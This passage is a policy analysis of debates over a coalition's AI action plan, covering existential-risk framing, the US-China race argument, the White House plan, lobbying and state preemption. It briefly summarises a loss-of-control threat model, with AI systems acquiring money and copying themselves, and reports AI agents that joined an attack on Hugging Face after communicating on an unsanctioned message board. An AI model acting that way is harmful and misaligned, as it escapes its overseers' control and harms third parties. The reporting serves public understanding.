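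In the chapter *AI’s False Gods* (2025), the institute argues that those most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. It says warnings that AI could kill everyone make it look immensely powerful, which attracts customers and investors, and encourage the idea of an arms race with China. The warnings also reduce a wide debate about how to use AI to a choice between going faster and going slower, and make AI engineers the relevant experts instead of the nurses and parents who know what the systems do in hospitals and classrooms.

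Part of this argument rested on a low opinion of the technology, and that part is out of date. The institute wrote of "the shallowness of today's AI models" and cited scholars who believe that AI can only remix what people have already made. It dismissed two difficult tests, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, as measures of a very narrow ability to answer closed-ended questions. In 2026, OpenAI's models solved two mathematical problems that had no existing answers to remix. In May an internal model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. In October the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* found similar dismissals of AI in The Nation, The New Republic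 and The New York Review of Books.

The political argument doesn't depend on AI models being shallow. If anything, a company with a very capable system has more power over other people than one with a bad system. But it is hard to establish that extinction talk drives investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, more simply attributes both the investment and the alarm to ChatGPT's success. It concedes that executives who oppose regulation while promoting self-regulation could draw attention away from current harms.

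Hoes and Gilardi (2025) directly tested a related claim, that fear of extinction makes people care less about present-day harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms, which concerned them much more in any case.

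This is good evidence about newspaper readers, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that it tells us less about governments and foundations. The institute has a better case there. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and the people they funded found jobs in AI companies, think tanks and the federal government. As far as anyone can tell, people who fight benefit algorithms have received no comparable funding, but those donors might never have paid for that work.

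### The reply from researchers who fear loss of control

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued that companies are building systems that act on their own before anyone knows how to make them reliably pursue the right goals. Such a system might win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself to other computers, after which humans might be unable to stop it. On this view, waiting for documented victims is a bad policy because a loss of control could be permanent, whereas a court can restore a wrongly refused benefit. The paper also lists social injustice among the harms of AI.

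The fear became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 700 agents had taken part, after supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* blames a chain of poor human decisions rather than a rogue AI. That reading is sensible but offers little reassurance about more capable systems, because the same companies will be making the decisions.

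The coalition's own argument also applies to catastrophic risk. A company that builds a dangerous system could profit from it while everyone else shares the danger and nobody can opt out. Leaving the subject out was therefore a choice about emphasis and allies. Experts don't divide neatly between the two sets of concerns. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to pick the three kinds of risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems got 21.6%.

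### An alliance and a quarrel

Some signatories have since allied with AI safety groups. In January 2026 about 90 people, including church leaders, conservative academics and union representatives, met in secret at a New Orleans hotel, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a Verge article reposted by the Institute for Family Studies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit known for warning about catastrophic risk, wrote the preamble for the meeting. In *Keep The Future Human* (2026), it described a "race to replace" people in their jobs and decisions that would concentrate power in "unaccountable institutions and their machines", a concern that a trade unionist could share without believing in superintelligence.

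The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, published in March. Five organisations on the People's AI Action Plan's printed list endorsed it: the teachers' union AFT, Public Citizen, Ekō, the Economic Security Project and the Tech Oversight Project. Other endorsers include the Future of Life Institute and two groups that campaign on catastrophic risk, ControlAI and Pause AI. The AI Now Institute is not among the endorsers.

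The quarrel resumed in late summer, when the heads of the leading AI companies began to issue alarming warnings themselves. Common Dreams reported in *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026) that Public Citizen had called the industry hypocritical for warning of cyberattacks after blocking regulation. The digital rights group Fight for the Future, another signatory, titled its September statement *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Brian Merchant, whose newsletter Blood in the Machine is also a signatory, was more suspicious. In *How the stories about all-powerful AI are swallowing the world* (2026), he argued that the extinction narrative was winning and would leave Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit".

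On 19 October 2026, the AI Now Institute, where Merchant is journalist in residence, held the People's AI Assembly, a large public event in New York, with More Perfect Union, a progressive media organisation. Mayor Zohran Mamdani told the audience that the rapid spread of AI was not inevitable and backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres. Coda Story's *Who will get to define the danger?* (2026), extracted in the AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*, describes an audience that overflowed onto the balconies and cheered Lina Khan, the former head of the FTC.

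The institute has not changed its position on extinction. In November its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" in a Wired article and recommended established risk assessment methods, according to the institute's summary. But engineers who use those methods on nuclear reactors routinely plan for accidents that have never happened, so Khlaaf may have more in common with people who warn about extinction than their disagreement suggests.

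## How does it answer the argument that America must win an AI race?

Neither the statement nor the press release mentions China. This is a large gap, because competition with China is the main justification for the policies the coalition opposes. The race argument is that the United States must outpace China in AI and therefore remove rules that slow its companies. Most of the coalition's answers to this argument come from the AI Now Institute.

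### The case for racing

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) carries the signatures of Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, the president's advisers on science, AI and national security. Their argument has four steps, and OpenAI's submission to the White House fills in the second and third:

1. AI leadership decides economic and military power. Whichever country builds the biggest AI industry will write the technical rules that others follow, and its economy and armed forces will gain the most.
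2. Rivals are close. The three advisers offer little evidence about Chinese models, but OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed the American lead to be "not wide" and shrinking.
3. Rules slow companies, and they slow American ones most. A state can enforce its AI law against a firm in California much more easily than against one in China.
4. Unnecessary rules must therefore go, because AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

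A person can accept the argument that America must win an AI race without liking technology companies. Freedom and privacy, which the coalition cares about, would also suffer if a government that censors its own citizens supplied much of the world's AI. A supporter of the race could add that Congress can always pass a rule later, but the country may never regain a lost lead. The AI Now Institute makes the opposite point about infrastructure, that the public will be paying for today's data centres for years, whether or not they turn out to be useful.

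### What the White House plan contains

The White House plan sets out 30 policy goals, with over 90 recommended actions, under three pillars:

- **Innovation** (15 goals) covers deregulation, open models, worker training, scientific research and the use of AI in government and the military.
- **Infrastructure** (8 goals) covers faster permits for data centres, a bigger electricity grid, chip factories and cybersecurity.
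- **International diplomacy and security** (7 goals) covers exports of American AI, controls on chip sales to rivals and protection against biological threats.

Some of what Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio recommend has little to do with deregulation. They concede that the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems "are poorly understood". They recommend a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (explaining why a model produced a particular output) and on keeping AI systems under control. They also want guidelines for federal agencies to evaluate AI systems, and secure places for researchers to test them in realistic conditions.

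For workers, the three advisers recommend putting education funds into AI skills, letting employers pay for AI training tax-free, and retraining people who lose their jobs to AI. A new research hub in the Department of Labor would study how AI affects employment.

The day before publication, Amba Kak predicted how the White House would respond to questions about jobs, air, water and children: "they're going to say, 'But what about China?'" (AI Now Institute, *Trump's AI action plan to mix tech industry wishlist*).

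She was half right about jobs. The White House plan calls workers "central" to its policy, but lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus* (2025) said it omits discrimination, pay and other legal issues that AI can raise at work. Under the plan, a nurse whose hospital buys a bad staffing tool might get a training course but would not gain the right to overrule the tool.

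Kak's prediction was almost exactly right about air and water. The infrastructure pillar opens by contrasting America's stagnant energy capacity with China's fast-growing grid, then recommends cutting back regulations under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. Children's online safety is not among the 30 goals, and the closest reference is to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against sexual deepfakes that Trump had already signed.

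### Do rules slow AI down?

The press release calls the choice between safety and innovation a false one. The president's advisers come close to agreeing in one passage, where they blame the slow adoption of AI in sectors such as health care on distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards", as well as on complex regulation. If they are right, a good rule could speed up adoption by giving hospitals a reason to trust the AI they buy.

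The claim that rivals are close has held up well. In December 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, ranked first among models that anyone can download on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But the gap in model quality may not be the right measure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* argues that Americans judge the race by benchmarks and data centres and rarely by the goals the Chinese set for themselves.

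But as China catches up, it becomes harder to argue that regulation holds a country back. According to American Affairs, a policy journal, China actively regulates algorithms, with registries of proprietary data and in some cases ethics committees, while the United States has been reluctant to do so. Chinese developers narrowed the gap under those rules, while Congress had passed hardly any of its own. This shows that a country can regulate its models and stay in the race. It doesn't prove that rules are harmless, because Chinese developers also benefit from heavy state subsidies for infrastructure and might have done even better without the rules.

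Moonshot also accepted weaker performance for the sake of safety. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), it removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, though it still led its class.

Direct evidence from the United States on the effects of AI regulation is scarce, partly because opponents tend to use the race argument to defeat bills before they can take effect. California's SB 1047 would have required documentation and reviews for a narrow class of very advanced models. Eight Democratic members of Congress warned that it could hurt the state's "innovation economy", and the governor vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI cites 781 state bills, but these are proposals, most of which never become law. The White House plan's section on red tape names no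 state law that has delayed an AI model.

Most of the coalition's demands have no bearing on the race. Banning supermarkets from setting personalized prices would not slow American AI research, and neither would requiring insurers to leave claim denials to doctors. Model developers would, however, have to spend some time and money on the required testing and documentation.

The pause on new data centres is the demand that really conflicts with racing. American Affairs finds that America's regulatory barriers are in physical construction, which the coalition's members want to slow down further. If computing power decides the race, the AI Now Institute's conditions for new data centres could set the United States back a long way. The institute's best reply is that DeepSeek matched leading American models at a far smaller scale, so perhaps computing power matters less than American companies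 assume. That was a reasonable reading in mid-2025, but a government that relied on it would be taking a large risk.

The coalition also claims that fair competition helps innovation. Both sides say they want such competition. Vice President JD Vance has argued that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents", and the White House plan proposes a financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics would not need long contracts with the largest cloud companies. The Open Markets Institute similarly wants AI "free from corporate gatekeeping". But the two sides differ over what to do about dominant companies, since none of the White House plan's 30 goals is about antitrust. The AI Now Institute expected Google to argue in court that breaking it up would harm national security, a use of the race argument to oppose competition.

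### How companies use the race

According to the AI Now Institute, people with industry ties have invoked an arms race with China since the mid-2010s, mostly when Congress was considering new rules. They used the argument against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a broad bill on AI accountability. This made anyone who asked for accountability seem to be harming the country.

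More recently, the institute argues, companies have used the race to win public money as well. It calls this "AI arms race 2.0" and dates it to the Biden administration, whose national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, strongly supported it. If AI is a strategic asset, the government has a reason to subsidise it, buy it and clear land for it. The institute says OpenAI has threatened to relocate if it doesn't get enough support.

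The submissions for the White House plan fit this account. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) reported that OpenAI cited China as a reason for relief from state AI laws and copyright limits on training data. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* described companies using DeepSeek's success to push for controversial policies.

The institute also cites a warning from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI, spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative that failed to meet its own goals. But one failed programme is weak evidence about today's technology, which works far better.

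The race argument may still be true even if companies profit from it, just as a country may need to fight a war that enriches arms manufacturers. The institute itself reports that limits on chip exports to China and other countries closed off a huge market for Nvidia and Oracle, which complicates the idea that the race is a corporate pretext. Companies would probably not have invented an argument that cost the leading chip designer so much. Kak's objection to how politicians use the argument is stronger, because "What about China?" is a fair question about export controls but doesn't answer a parent who asks about a chatbot.

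### Did technology companies write the plan?

The press release predicted a plan "written by and for tech billionaires". After the plan was published, Sarah Myers West repeated the charge in the AI Now Institute's *Trump unveils AI plan that aims to clamp down on regulations*.

The "by" half of the charge fits Sacks best. He is a technology investor, and Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* reports that he and his firm still held more than 400 investments in AI-related companies after he sold some of his best-known holdings. But Rubio is a career politician, and the primary author, according to Chen (2026) in *The Big AI State*, was Dean Ball, who came to the White House from think tanks.

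The best way to test the second half is to compare what companies requested with what they got. Rishi Dinesh, a Georgetown University student, did this for seven companies. The table combines his results with other reports on the submissions.

| Request | Who asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal override of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Amazon | Only advice to limit some federal funding |
| Exemptions from environmental review for data centres | OpenAI | In the plan |
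| A nationwide water permit for data centres | Meta | The plan advised exploring it |
| More federal capacity to evaluate models | Amazon, Anthropic | In the plan |
| Support for open models | Meta | In the plan |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google | Not in the plan |
| Looser chip export rules for more countries | OpenAI, Google | The plan stressed enforcement instead |
| Transparency standards for AI developers | Anthropic | Not in the plan |

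Dinesh, in *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, concludes that the similarities are no coincidence, because the law requires agencies to consider the comments they receive. But that duty applies to binding regulations, and the White House plan is only advisory, as the IAPP points out. He also credits Meta for the plan's support for open models, saying no other leading company raised the subject, but OpenAI's submission argued for both open and closed models. Some groups outside the industry also supported open models. Just Security reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, which signed the People's AI Action Plan, wanted America to stay at the forefront of open models.

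The water permit is much stronger evidence of influence. A developer who builds across a wetland or stream normally needs an individual permit, which can add a couple of years to a project. For some activities, the government gives blanket approval instead. Meta argued that data centres should get blanket approval too, which a reporter interviewed in PBS's *The environmental consequences of Big Tech's push to ease regulations* called a "specific ask" from the company. The White House plan took up the request and cited the same section of the Clean Water Act.

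Even then the industry got only part of what it wanted. In January 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers added data centres by name to an existing permit for commercial buildings but declined to make larger changes, according to the law firm Sidley's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications*. In May, data centre lobbyists were asking for more, Willson (2026) reported in *Energy, AI groups call for expanding streamlined water permits*.

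The lobbying figures are large, but they don't show how much went to lobbying about an AI race. The $36 million that eight firms spent in the first half of 2025 covers lobbying on every subject. According to Minkin's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes, Big Tech's Lobbying*, it includes $5.4 million from ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, which presumably did not lobby for the United States to beat China. The eight firms spent $71 million over the whole year, including $4.95 million from Nvidia, almost eight times what it spent in 2024.

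Lobbying spending kept growing in 2026. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) counted $41.8 million in the first half of the year for a larger group of companies and trade associations, 10% more than the same group spent a year earlier. Not all of this lobbying opposed regulation. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in those six months, and its second-quarter lobbying covered export controls and AI safety standards, among other issues, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

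The phrase "for tech billionaires" is fair for the infrastructure pillar but exaggerated for the rest. The companies did very well on permits, but they failed to get the two things that OpenAI had tied most closely to China, a federal override of state laws and the freedom to use copyrighted material.

### The threat to state laws

Under the White House plan, agencies with discretionary funds for AI should consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. The plan also says Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but it doesn't define "prudent" or "burdensome".

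The White House plan threatens states with the loss of federal money, as the defeated state AI moratorium did. The moratorium would have been a law with a fixed term, tied to one broadband programme. The plan's version is weaker because it leaves every state law in force, but it has no end date, and a state can't tell in advance which laws will cost it money. Dinesh goes too far in calling this preemption in practice, because actual preemption "will require an act of Congress", as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its submission.

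In December 2025 Trump went further with Executive Order 14365. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of the remaining broadband money from states with laws it considered onerous. A president can't suspend a state law by decree, so the task force still has to persuade judges, though Issue One calls the order a "moratorium". Maryland and New Jersey still restricted surveillance pricing in 2026.

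Only Congress could settle the matter, and unions have lobbied it to set strong federal rules. In a letter published by the Economic Policy Institute, they warned that a "static, insufficient federal framework" would soon leave workers unprotected. The AFL-CIO, which is not on the coalition's printed list, signed the letter alongside coalition members such as the AFT and the Center for Democracy & Technology.

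By early December 2026 the debate in Congress had moved some way in their direction. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals on the most advanced AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the regulator these powers over individual models, but it would not set binding federal safety standards for all developers, so it falls short of what the unions wanted.
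- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

None of these bills is law. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature. Schiff's proposal resembles the burden of proof that Accountable Tech and its partners borrowed from drug approval in 2023. But the bills have gained momentum mostly from fear of dangerous models, a subject the People's AI Action Plan leaves out. They would protect states' freedom to ban surveillance pricing or limit AI in hospitals, but they would not enact either measure themselves.

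### Is deregulation the right target?

The press release describes an industry that wants the government out of its way. A signatory has since argued that this misses half of the story. In *The Big AI State*, published by the research institute Data & Society in January 2026, Chen writes that the problem "is not that President Trump is deregulating the AI industry" but that the government is using its power to build the industry up. He describes three kinds of support:

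- Cheaper construction. The administration has offered federal land for data centres and ordered officials to arrange loans, grants and tax incentives. It also exempted computer equipment from tariffs, at an estimated cost of $19 billion in 2025.
- Export finance. Federal lenders and insurers are to help American companies build data centres abroad.
- Ownership. The government bought 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion and 15% of MP Materials, a rare earths producer, for $400 million.

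*AI First*, by Yau, Haugen and colleagues, makes a similar case, and the AI Now Institute's 2025 roadmap had already described the shift from deregulation to industrial policy. The revision therefore applies more to the coalition's slogans than to its research.

The slogan "massive handout" suits a tariff exemption worth billions, though it did not fit Executive Order 14179. It suits the Intel deal less well than the exemption, because the public received shares in return. Chen also admits that the sums of public money are modest for now.

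The larger change is in what the coalition could ask for. If the government is already steering the industry, the race argument can no longer simply be that companies should be left alone, and the public can ask for something in return for its support. Chen suggests board seats, worker representation, and labour and climate conditions. These conditions would be easier to defend against the question about China than a pause on construction, because the data centres would still get built. But the administration took no board seats at Intel, and the White House plan rejects "extraneous policy requirements" for companies that receive chip subsidies.

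They would not suit every signatory. Chen asks whether the government should run whole sectors as public utilities, while the Open Markets Institute wants more competitors. Public ownership would also give more power to whoever is president. Chen raises this problem as a question for further research and doesn't offer a solution.
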